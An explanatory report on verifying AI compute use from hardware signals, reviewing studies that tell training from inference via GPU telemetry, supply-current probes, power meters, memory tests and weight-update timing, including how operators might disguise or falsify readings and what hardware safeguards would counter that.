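# Inferring how an AI model was trained, and for what objective, from hardware measurements

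## What training does to a chip and what can be measured from outside

Chips training an AI model draw current, heat up, fill their memory and send data to one another. An outsider with suitable instruments can record much of this without seeing the code, the training data or the model. What can the outsider learn from these recordings alone about how the chips' owner trains a model?

The question comes mainly from proposals for regulation and arms control. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that governments check compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the specialized chips that such runs need. Inspecting the software directly would reveal far more, but few states or companies would allow it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that in some futures a government will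 guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The *operator* runs the chips, and the *verifier* is an outside party that checks the operator and does not trust its statements. The *workload* of a chip or cluster is the computation it is running at the time.

### A training step and an inference request

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in small repeated steps. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a study that recorded the current of a GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs), divides each step into three phases. In the *forward pass*, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model layer by layer and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error in the model's output. In the *backward pass*, it works from the last layer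 to the first, computing a gradient for each weight, which indicates how a small change in that weight would alter the loss. The *optimizer update* then changes the weights.

The forward and backward passes are mostly multiplications of large matrices, which keep the arithmetic units busy and the power draw high. During the update, the chip fetches each weight, its gradient and usually some running averages from memory, does a few operations on them and writes the results back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the speed of memory to limit this phase, which makes it electrically quieter than the rest of the step. The update makes training stand out more than anything else in their recordings.

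In a large run, thousands of chips each process a different slice of the batch, so they finish the backward pass with different gradients and have to synchronize by combining them before the update. While they exchange data, much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle and power falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle of high and low power repeats about once per second. The rate at which steps repeat is called the *iteration cadence*. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster at the same time, and the cycle can show up on the meter of an entire building.

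Inference is the use of a model to produce outputs. A request to a language model has two phases. In *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic and power. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it fetches the weights from memory again but does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so Scher and Thiergart expect lower utilization and power draw than in prefill.

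Servers handle many requests at once, adding and dropping them at every decode step. Kimpson and colleagues reason that these constant changes leave inference without a characteristic frequency, but they built their model of inference themselves and tested it only on simulated power. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update, so the weights don't change.

Training and inference are still hard to tell apart in a short measurement, because each part of a training step has a rough counterpart in inference. Prefill is a forward pass, and decode, like the optimizer update, is limited by memory access. A verifier therefore has to look for the combination of these parts and its repetition.

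### Operation counts

The standard rule of thumb is that inference takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training about 6. In a forward pass, each weight multiplies one number and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. At each layer, the chip computes one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, which it passes back to the previous layer. This adds about 4 operations, for a total of 6. The optimizer update adds little to this total because it happens once per batch, not once per token.

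For a model with 70 billion parameters:

- inference takes 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token;
- training takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token;
- training on ten trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Shavit puts the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training runs commonly achieve around half of the theoretical peak, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). At that rate, the ten-trillion-token run needs about 97,000 chip-days, or just under ten days on 10,000 chips. Training the same model on a further 100 million tokens needs slightly less than one chip-day.

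These figures are approximate and leave out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. For models that send each token through only some of their parameters, only those parameters count. Operators often discard intermediate results during the forward pass to save memory, then recompute them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the count from 6 to 8. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that takes 10²⁵ operations in theory but 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the chips, and they worry that an operator could hide other work in the difference.

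A count of operations also cannot identify the workload. A GPU that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could be training the 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,200 tokens a second or reading prompts at about 3,600. A power reading would not even give the verifier an unambiguous count, because the energy per operation depends on the kind of work. Baker and colleagues expect that the verifier might get only a set of possible counts, with one number if the chip was training in some configuration and another if it was serving users.

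### Training methods and objectives

*Pretraining* starts from random weights and trains on a very large general dataset. For a language model the usual task is to predict the next token of a text.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. In *supervised* fine-tuning, the data pairs inputs with the outputs the developer wants, such as questions with good answers. Each training step has the same parts as in pretraining.

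*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with less computation by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. Gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers, but the chip no longer computes derivatives for the frozen weights, so it does about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The optimizer update shrinks much more, because it applies to only a small fraction of the parameters. This makes training harder to detect, since the optimizer update is the phase that reveals it.

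In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own training material, called *rollouts*, which are outputs or sequences of actions. A program might score them by checking a mathematical answer, or a second model might score them by predicting what people would prefer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The hardware therefore does both kinds of work described above, since generating rollouts is inference and learning from them takes backward passes and updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives other reasons why the line between training and inference may not remain a useful boundary for governance, including the growing capability that models gain from extra computation at inference time.

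The *objective* is the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes, together with the data, labels or rewards that define it. Two training runs can therefore have different objectives even if they differ only in their data. For example, two runs could fine-tune the same model on equally long examples, one teaching it to refuse requests for malware and the other to comply. Both would minimize the same formula, using matrices of the same size in the same order, and only the numbers inside the matrices would differ. Shavit made the general point in 2023 that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

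### What a verifier can measure

Six channels come up repeatedly in this literature.

| Channel | What it reads | How often | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip telemetry | Utilization, memory used, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic with the host computer | Once a second in Rahman and Tajdari's study | The operator's software, unless the hardware prevents tampering |
| Performance counters | Events inside the chip | For each small program the chip runs | The operator's software, with the same exception |
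| Current probe | Changes in the supply current of one GPU | Hundreds of thousands to millions of times a second | The verifier |
| Facility power meter | Total power of a rack or site | Around ten times a second | The verifier |
| Memory observation | Part of the weights held on a chip | At random, on average once in ten days per chip in Shavit's worked example | Signed firmware on the operator's chip |
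| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers, or in and out of the site | Continuously, with storage of samples | Devices that both sides have vetted |

Telemetry is the easiest measurement to collect, because NVIDIA's GPUs already report the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Polling them does not measurably slow the workload or expose the model or its data. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who owns the machines could invent the readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while running something else, and better analysis of the readings would not help. Rahman and Tajdari's results for hardware owners assume that a mechanism in the chip prevents this tampering. A cloud company monitoring a customer can trust the readings more, since the customer controls its own programs but not the system underneath them.

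Performance counters give much more detailed data, but reading them slows a job too much for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of reading them with NVIDIA's profiling tool at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, which would turn a one-hour job into one of 13 to 54 hours.

A current probe works without the operator's software. The studies so far use a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the coil's output ten million times a second in five-second recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sampled about 200,000 times a second and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. The slower rate probably loses little, because Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the signal from AI workloads below about 20,000 cycles per second. The coil responds only to changes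 in current, so it does not measure average power.

An operator who cannot touch a probe can fool it only by changing the workload. The verifier needs physical access to the machines and a way to protect the probe. Baker and colleagues estimate that putting one sensor on every data-centre AI chip would require millions of devices.

Metering at the rack or the building's power input takes far fewer meters, and they are easier to retrofit. But they are about a million times slower than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, and they measure only the total power drawn by everything behind them, after the power supplies have smoothed it. At the building level, that total includes cooling and ordinary processors. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a meter that samples twice a second is fast enough to follow the iteration cadence, but its readings don't show what each chip did.

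The remaining two channels are closer to the model itself. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware interrupts the work at a random moment, copies the weights then in memory and stores a *hash* of them, a short code that does not reveal the weights but lets the verifier check any copy the operator later produces. The random timing is meant to stop the operator from swapping in false weights just beforehand. Because an operator with unlimited physical access might defeat the firmware, inspectors would also examine a sample of chips for tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) addresses the harder case in which the verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. It uses timing and memory behaviour as signs of activity, which correlate with real computation but are not enough to identify it.

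Network taps can be placed at several points in a data centre. According to Baker and colleagues, links between individual chips carry data on the order of a terabyte per second over proprietary hardware that is hard to modify. Links between servers carry around a tenth of that and are easier to reach, but a tap there reveals less. If it recorded everything, it would still fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, and encryption could make the recorded data unreadable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping all traffic in and out at the edge of the data centre. This is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving, but does not directly prevent the work.

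A tap that records only the volume and timing of traffic takes a physical measurement, much like a power reading. Recording the contents of the traffic, or taking a snapshot of memory, may capture the numbers used in the computation, which would make it a partial inspection of the model and data that the operator wanted to keep secret.

### Four separate questions

A verifier might use any of these instruments to find out whether a chip is training at all, what kind of training it is doing, what objective the training serves, or whether the work matches what the operator declared. A method that works for one of these questions may not work for another.

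Training a model differs physically from serving it, because serving involves no backward pass or optimizer update. The kind of training is harder to identify. Pretraining and fine-tuning can run identical steps and differ in how long they run and what they start from, while reinforcement learning also generates rollouts. The objective may leave no physical trace at all, as with the two malware runs. Scher and Thiergart think high-level chip measurements are unlikely to help a verifier establish even which data or model architecture a developer used.

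To check a *declaration*, the operator's statement of what its chips are running, a verifier has to decide whether the measurements fit a known workload rather than identify an unknown one. Kimpson tests a *signature check*, which compares new readings with recordings of the declared work and flags readings that don't match. Baker and colleagues propose combining physical measurements with *re-execution*, in which trusted chips rerun part of the declared computation to check whether it gives the reported result.

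Proposals for monitoring compute have needed at least a way to tell whether a chip is training a model, since even a simple reporting threshold for large training runs depends on recognizing a run. Some proposals need more. Shavit's list of properties that rules might cover includes the contents of the training data and the share of steps that use reinforcement learning. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also hope that secure hardware could support reports on data and training techniques. In 2023, Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and he wrote that some fraction of the chips would have to remain exempt from his monitoring until someone found a reliable test.

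## Telling training from inference on a single chip

Three years after Shavit described this gap, two studies tested ways to fill it by measuring one chip at a time. Each trained a *classifier*, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples to identify the type of workload behind a new measurement. Rahman and Tajdari used the readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on the power cable. Both classifiers labelled about 97 or 98 percent of their test recordings correctly. They can label a workload only as training, inference or other, so pretraining and fine-tuning get the same label.

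In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected that cloud companies could probably use data they already hold to tell large-scale training from inference. They thought a company would need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as the type of training data. They also listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem.

### Earlier work on recognizing programs

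Supercomputing researchers had already identified programs from their power draw, usually to save electricity or catch misuse. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues connected external meters to the power supplies of an IBM server and sampled them 200 times a second. They ran each benchmark in a standard supercomputing set ten times on the server's ordinary processors. They then labelled new recordings by finding the most similar old ones.

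Köhler and colleagues scored the result with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) with *recall* (the share of real cases that raise an alarm). The average F1 over the benchmarks was 98 percent for one way of dividing the work among processors and 85 percent for another. Their work followed up a study by Copos and Peisert, who monitored the power use of whole racks to catch undesired jobs such as cryptocurrency mining. That study reached up to 97 percent precision and 95 percent recall.

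In Köhler's experiment, the classifier had learned from examples of every program it was tested on. This is close to checking a declared workload against recordings of it. A verifier without a declaration will encounter programs that nobody has recorded, and has to hope that unfamiliar training resembles familiar training more than it resembles other workloads.

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 18 GPU programs by their power spikes and their use of memory and arithmetic units, so that cluster managers could choose suitable limits on clock speed. Programs from quite different fields behaved alike. This similarity helps with managing power, but it may make it harder to infer a program's purpose from its electrical behaviour.

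*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters to check the size of a model during inference. A customer could, for example, use this to confirm that a cloud company is serving a model at least as large as promised. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests the check with promised minimum sizes of 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size. A working check should accept the smaller figure and reject the larger.

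According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It doesn't distinguish training from inference, and its counters take too long to read for continuous monitoring, so Rahman and Tajdari used only telemetry.

### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, NVIDIA's management library, to collect their nine readings on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre GPU. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

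| Label | Runs | What the chips were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | 180 ordinary supervised runs, 224 distributed runs, 42 LoRA runs, 421 runs disguised as other work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of other models such as speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of an idle GPU, 14 miscellaneous |

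*Arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory, is not enough on its own to distinguish training from other work on a chip. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations on an H100 that involved no training, and 101 of them (35 percent) fell inside the range that training occupies. Some prefill runs matched training almost exactly. The researchers had picked these configurations as difficult cases, so 35 percent isn't an error rate for ordinary work.

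The classifier therefore also uses changes over time. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long for their main results, and computed 166 numbers, or *features*, for each window. Of these, 117 are summary statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the spread, with 13 for each of the nine readings. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which compare utilization, power or memory use with its value a few seconds earlier and are high if a pattern repeats at that interval. The rest include the slope of memory use, the time memory use takes to level off, regular cycles in power and the fraction of time the chip is idle.

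They then fitted a *random forest*, which combines the answers of many decision trees, here 400. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varies by more than a set amount or whether memory use is still rising, and ends in a label. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the examples used to fit it. Each tree in the forest is therefore fitted to a different random sample of the examples and restricted to a random choice of features at each test. This makes the trees err in different ways, so combining their answers cancels many of the mistakes.

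In the version meant for deployment, one forest uses all the features to classify the workload as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference from the shape and rhythm of the readings, without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. This keeps the second forest from learning, for example, that a certain wattage means training, which might be true for one GPU model but not another.

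To test the random forest, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, fitted it to four and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this for each group. On the yes-or-no question of whether a window contained training:

- accuracy was 98.21 percent;
- precision was 97.39 percent, so about 1 alarm in 38 was false;
- recall was 98.90 percent, so the forest missed about 1 training window in 91;
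- the false-positive rate was 3.06 percent, meaning that it labelled about 1 in 33 of the other windows as training.

Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, reached only 89.81 percent. The difference suggests that much of the information is in combinations of features.

Shortening the window to five seconds barely reduced accuracy, which was still 98.15 percent, even though a window that short holds only about five readings of each kind. Sampling once a second also can't properly track a cycle shorter than two seconds, and a training step took 1.06 to 1.24 seconds in three of the larger models that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. So the forest probably can't pick out individual forward passes and updates in many runs. It more likely relies on coarser signs, such as how memory fills up and how much the power readings vary.

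### How far the 98 percent carries over

When few of the monitored chips are training, a false-positive rate of 3 percent can make most alarms false. Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips, of which 100 are training. If the classifier checks each chip once and makes errors at the rates above, it will flag about 99 of the 100, along with about 303 of the other 9,900, so about a quarter of the alarms will be correct. Precision was much higher in the study because more than 60 percent of the runs were training.

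Checking the same chip again may not help much, since a legitimate job that looks like training in one window could well look like it in the next. The classifier outputs a probability as well as a label, so the verifier can require a higher probability before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a cloud company would do this to avoid accusing its customers, while a regulator looking for secret training runs would accept more false alarms to catch more of them.

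The average also mixes easy cases with hard ones, because it covers nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones. The classifier made no errors on new runs of undisguised jobs like those it was fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari also left out each ordinary workload in turn and fitted the classifier only to the other ordinary ones. Accuracy on the omitted workload averaged 97.6 percent. That figure is the most relevant for a verifier who expects unfamiliar but undisguised workloads.

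The classifier made fewer errors on unfamiliar chips than in the main test. Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for all nine. Accuracy was 100 percent on every model except the B200, for which their results table gives 99.80 percent and their text 99.4. Errors were probably rare because many of the jobs run on each new chip had also run on the other eight models, so little of the workload was new to the classifier.

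The classifier needs examples from a range of chips. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 percent on data-centre GPUs, while those fitted to one data-centre GPU model stayed above 90 percent on another. All nine GPUs in the study are NVIDIA products released since 2020, so it has no results for Google's TPUs or for chips from AMD and Huawei. Its largest machine held eight GPUs.

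The classifier averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on disguises it had seen no examples of. Including disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier lowered the average to 92.2 percent, as detection of those fell to 43–87 percent. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the average for unseen disguises as 98.2 percent, but that is the overall accuracy.) Disguises were much less effective when training was spread over several GPUs, with at least 99.6 percent of it detected.

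Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the verifier, partly because the classifier caught every disguise once it had labelled examples. But an operator hiding a training run won't supply those examples, so the results for unseen disguises are a better guide.

They also argue from physics that an operator can shift the extra energy of training around but can't eliminate it without training less. The argument is sound, but the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed, so energy, like a count of operations, can support a conclusion about training but can't establish it.

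### Falsified telemetry

All these results assume the readings are genuine. If an operator replayed readings from an earlier inference job, the classifier would correctly label them as inference, even if the chip were training a model.

For a regulator monitoring the owner of the chips, Rahman and Tajdari say that the hardware must provide three guarantees:

1. **A tamper-resistant way to read the counters.** The monitoring program has to get its values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Without this, the operator's software can return any values it likes.
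2. **An authenticated channel to the verifier.** The GPU signs its readings with a key rooted in the hardware, which prevents the operator from substituting other readings along the way. Each signature must also include a fresh, single-use number, so that the operator can't send an old recording again.
3. **Secure boot of the monitoring software.** The hardware confirms that the monitoring program, the code that computes the features and the classifier are the approved versions. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

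A monitor needs accurate readings, a secure channel and a trustworthy classifier. A signature shows which chip sent a reading and that nobody changed it afterwards, but a chip with compromised firmware can still sign a false reading. Accurate readings sent over a secure channel are also no use if the operator has replaced the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari didn't build or test any of these protections. They say their result moves the problem from machine learning to hardware security, which seems right. Until someone supplies the hardware, a regulator can learn little about an owner's chips from the 98 percent figure.

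A separate power measurement would make false GPU power readings harder to sustain. On a desktop computer with one GPU, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with that measured by a smart plug at the wall. Across 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle baseline, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. An operator who faked the GPU's readings on this machine would have to keep them consistent with the plug's.

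The plug also recorded power that the GPU's telemetry misses. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs. However, the plug is only a rough check on telemetry. The typical error was 38 watts even for ordinary workloads, and a power meter can't confirm the other eight readings.

### A current probe on one H200

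Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU, instead of using the chip's own readings. They recorded the current in the five-second traces described above, sampled ten million times per second.

Of the 930 ordinary traces, 680 come from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model ten times on each of four workloads: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and *gradient accumulation*, in which the chip adds up gradients from several small batches before making one update. They loaded the model afresh for each run so that leftovers from earlier work wouldn't affect the recording. The other 250 traces come from 25 workloads unrelated to AI models, such as sorting, copying memory, plain matrix multiplication and an idle chip.

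They too used two random forests in sequence, the first to separate AI from other work and the second to separate training from inference. The forests use only 30 features, 22 of which describe how the current's fluctuations are distributed between low and high frequencies. The other eight describe how the signal behaves over time, including how often it repeats and how much of the window is quiet. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the signal.

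For the main test, Gargiulo and Kulp fitted the forests without any examples from the language models used for testing. The forests were 97 percent accurate over the three labels, and their F1 score, averaged equally over the labels, was 0.955. Labelling every trace as training would have been 55 percent accurate.

The backward pass is too similar to the forward pass to make training easy to recognize on its own. The optimizer update stands out because it does little arithmetic for the data it moves. For most of the 17 models, each batch held 8 sequences of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, full fine-tuning performs roughly 25,000 operations with each weight during the forward and backward passes, and perhaps a dozen during the update.

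In the traces, the update appears as a brief, deep dip between long, fairly level stretches. An idle chip is quiet too, but its remaining fluctuations are mostly high-frequency noise, while the update's are mostly slow. The forward pass, backward pass and update differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

Because the useful signal changes slowly, the verifier can use a slower instrument. When Gargiulo and Kulp downsampled their recordings by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent.

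The same dip helped detect disguised training. Detection of the hardest disguise fell to 48–88 percent when the classifier had no examples of it, but adding a rule that looks for a single brief dip restored detection to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp calibrated the rule to raise no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it raised some on recordings they had held out of the calibration.

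A more serious limitation is that the inference traces contain only forward passes over whole batches, as in prefill, with the same batch size as in training. This keeps the experiment clean, because training and inference with a given model differ only in the task. But a chip that serves a language model also spends much of its time on decode, which is limited by memory access much as the optimizer update is.

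Jain and colleagues recorded the power use of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an AMD GPU. Prefill took about one second and the decode that followed took more than two, with very different power behaviour. A server that alternates between the two might look more like training to a current probe than the inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's traces did, but they didn't test this.

The telemetry study includes 264 runs of language-model inference, but Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the workloads they left out. A regulator would probably see this kind of work more than any other, but neither study measured how often a classifier would mistake it for training.

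### What an external sensor gains and costs

An operator who can't touch the probe can mislead it only by changing the workload, which slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown from their disguises for four of the models, which trained 28 to 69 percent slower than with ordinary full fine-tuning. An operator willing to accept that slowdown could still try, but a large run would need more chips or more time.

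Gargiulo and Kulp also say the probe's speed allows detection from much shorter recordings, 5 seconds compared with 15 to 60 for telemetry. That advantage is doubtful for ordinary workloads, because the telemetry classifier reached 98.15 percent with 5-second windows. A fast probe should help more when the evidence is a dip lasting a small fraction of a second, which readings taken once a second can easily miss. The two studies used different chips, models and disguises, so comparing their detection rates directly doesn't mean much.

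With the probe, the verifier gets only a detailed record of changes in current and gives up eight of the nine readings, including memory use and traffic with the host computer. It also needs access to the machines, protection for the probe, and regulations that allow it to install the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably have to monitor continuously on site. A cloud company can collect telemetry from its existing machines without any of this.

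The probe results also come from a single physical GPU, and nobody has shown that a classifier fitted to one H200 works on another. Gargiulo and Kulp are somewhat encouraged that the telemetry classifier transferred well between GPU models, but current traces depend on the power circuitry as well as the chip. They suggest using the probe as an additional layer of defence or combining its signal with telemetry. If the two were combined, an operator would have to invent nine telemetry readings that agree, second by second, with a current measurement it doesn't control.

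## Memory use, weight updates and traffic between chips

The classifiers for telemetry and supply current learn from examples what training usually looks like. Three other signals follow more directly from what training has to do. Training needs memory for more than the weights, it changes the weights, and it has to combine gradients when a run is spread over many chips. A verifier can estimate the size of each effect with simple arithmetic.

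The appendix to Scher and Thiergart's report rates several such signals by rough feasibility and expected development time:

| Signal | Feasibility | Development time | Their main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Low | Under 1 year | Training doesn't reliably use higher precision than inference |
| Changes to weights in memory | Medium | Under 3 years | It is unclear how to build this or how reliable it would be |
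| Traffic within a server | Medium | Under 1 year | Training and inference both benefit from closely linked chips |
| Limits on traffic between servers | High | Under 1 year | Better methods of distributed training may defeat them |

Precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, does not reliably distinguish training from inference. A verifier might expect 16 bits in training and 8 in inference, but Scher and Thiergart point out that Inflection AI, an AI developer, trained a large model with 8-bit numbers. An operator can also serve a model in 16 bits, which would make permitted inference look like training.

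### Memory footprint

To run a model, a chip needs its weights, which take 2 bytes each in a 16-bit format. Ordinary training with Adam, a widely used optimizer, takes 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, which keeps small changes from disappearing in rounding;
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square.

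LoRA needs the extra 14 bytes only for the small matrices it trains. If these hold 0.5 percent as many parameters as the model, a 70-billion-parameter model needs the following:

| Workload | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Full training with Adam | 70 billion × 16 bytes | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA training | 140 GB + 0.35 billion × 16 bytes | About 146 GB |

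An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights fit on two chips for inference, but full training needs at least 14. Training also needs space for the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass.

The eightfold difference is useful only to a verifier who knows the model's size. A reading of 140 GB is consistent with inference on a model with 70 billion parameters or full training of one with just under 9 billion. A reading from a single chip is even less informative, because operators routinely divide the optimizer's data among many chips. Dividing the 1,120 GB among 128 chips puts less than 9 GB on each.

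Serving many users can also fill the memory. To avoid reprocessing a conversation for every new token, a server keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a *key-value cache*. For a model built like Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token. The 980 GB difference between full training and inference is enough to cache about 3 million tokens, or 300 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. Serving software often reserves memory for the cache in advance, so memory use can be high even when few people are using the model.

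LoRA almost removes the signal, since 6 GB is easy to mistake for a small cache. Memory is more useful for ruling out some training runs. Eight H100s with no connection to other chips have 640 GB in total, enough to train a model of at most 40 billion parameters with ordinary Adam. This limit is not strict, because some optimizers store their averages in fewer bits and some training software moves them to the host computer's memory.

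### Testing memory on an untrusted chip

A verifier usually learns how much memory is in use from the chip's own report, which the operator may be able to falsify. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues looked for measurements that would work even if the operator had modified both the GPU and its host computer.

Their memory test first fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At a random moment, the verifier sends a fresh random number. The GPU has to read the stored data in an unpredictable order and return a hash that depends on both the data and the number. The verifier checks the hash and how long it took to arrive. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower link, so the answer arrives late.

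With 60 GB of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of response times didn't overlap. Monfared and colleagues also ran the test while the GPU was serving language models. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, needed more memory than the chip had, so it pushed part of the test data to the host, which made the responses visibly slower.

They also tried three kinds of puzzle that compete with other work for the chip's processing units:

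- a search for an input whose hash falls below a target, which many parts of the chip can work on at once;
- a long chain of squarings, which the chip has to do in order;
- multiplications of matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which use the same specialized units as AI models.

The verifier sends puzzles repeatedly and averages the solution times. A high average suggests that something else is using the chip. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, the hash puzzle took somewhat longer while a model with 1.1 billion parameters was running, and longer still with one of 7 billion. The matrix puzzle slowed in the same way on an H100. The verifier needs many rounds because search times vary a lot by chance. Times for the squaring chain are much more consistent.

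The puzzles draw extra power and memory the whole time, and the search and squaring puzzles noticeably slow permitted work. The memory test has a negligible effect on power and speed, but its stored data leaves only 20 GB of an H100's memory free. That is enough to run a model with about 10 billion parameters or to train one with 1.25 billion using ordinary Adam. The test would suit a chip that the operator says is idle or running a small model, but would be a heavy burden on one serving a large model. It also doesn't stop an operator from splitting a larger training job among many chips.

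Monfared and colleagues ran their probes only alongside inference, not training, so a late answer shows that a chip is busy or short of memory, but not why. They set no formal thresholds and report no false-positive or false-negative rates.

The method also assumes that the chip being tested produces the answer. The researchers check this using small rounding differences between GPU models. They accept that another GPU of the same model could answer instead, because the check can't distinguish between the two. This is a large gap in a data centre with thousands of identical GPUs.

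### Writes to the weights

Weight changes are closer to the definition of training than memory use is. A monitor could watch for writes to the weights directly or look for the time those writes take.

Adam reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter in each update. It reads the gradient, the 32-bit weight and the two averages, which come to 14 bytes. It then writes back the 32-bit weight, both averages and a new 16-bit weight, another 14 bytes. The H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded can move about 4.8 terabytes per second to and from memory. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the shortest possible update times are:

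- **Full training:** 4 billion × 28 bytes = 112 GB, which takes about 23 milliseconds.
- **LoRA with 0.5 percent as many parameters:** 20 million × 28 bytes = 0.56 GB, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

With 4,096 tokens in a batch and 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the forward and backward passes of full training take about 200 milliseconds, so the update is roughly a tenth of the step. For LoRA, the passes take about 130 milliseconds and the update takes less than a thousandth of that. A current probe taking 38,000 samples per second would record nearly 900 during the update in full training but only four or five during LoRA's.

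Real updates take longer, because memory rarely reaches its top speed and the software needs time to start each operation. For LoRA, this starting time could be longer than the data transfer, so the dip in an actual trace may be wider than calculated. Gradient accumulation weakens the signal by making updates less frequent. If the chip processes eight batches before each update, full training has one 23-millisecond update about every 1.6 seconds.

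A monitor that watches memory directly wouldn't depend on the length of the dip, but it would have to identify which part of memory holds the weights, because other workloads also overwrite memory constantly. Inference writes to the key-value cache, and a climate simulation overwrites its arrays at every time step. Weights can also change on a chip that isn't training, as when an operator replaces a model with a newer version or reinforcement learning sends new weights to chips that generate rollouts. To catch LoRA, the monitor would also have to find and watch the small matrices that LoRA adds.

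Shavit's proposed snapshots are an early form of this idea. If a chip serves the same model all week, two snapshots of its weights from that week should have the same hash. A different hash shows that the weights changed, but not by how much, because changing even one weight produces an unrelated hash. To find out whether the operator trained the model or replaced it, the verifier needs the operator's account of where the weights came from. Shavit's design requires the operator to supply a record of the training that produced each snapshot. Scher and Thiergart give this kind of logging a medium rating and expect it to take one to five years.

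### Traffic between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, and large training runs would take too long on a few chips, so developers divide the work among many. They do this in three main ways, often in combination.

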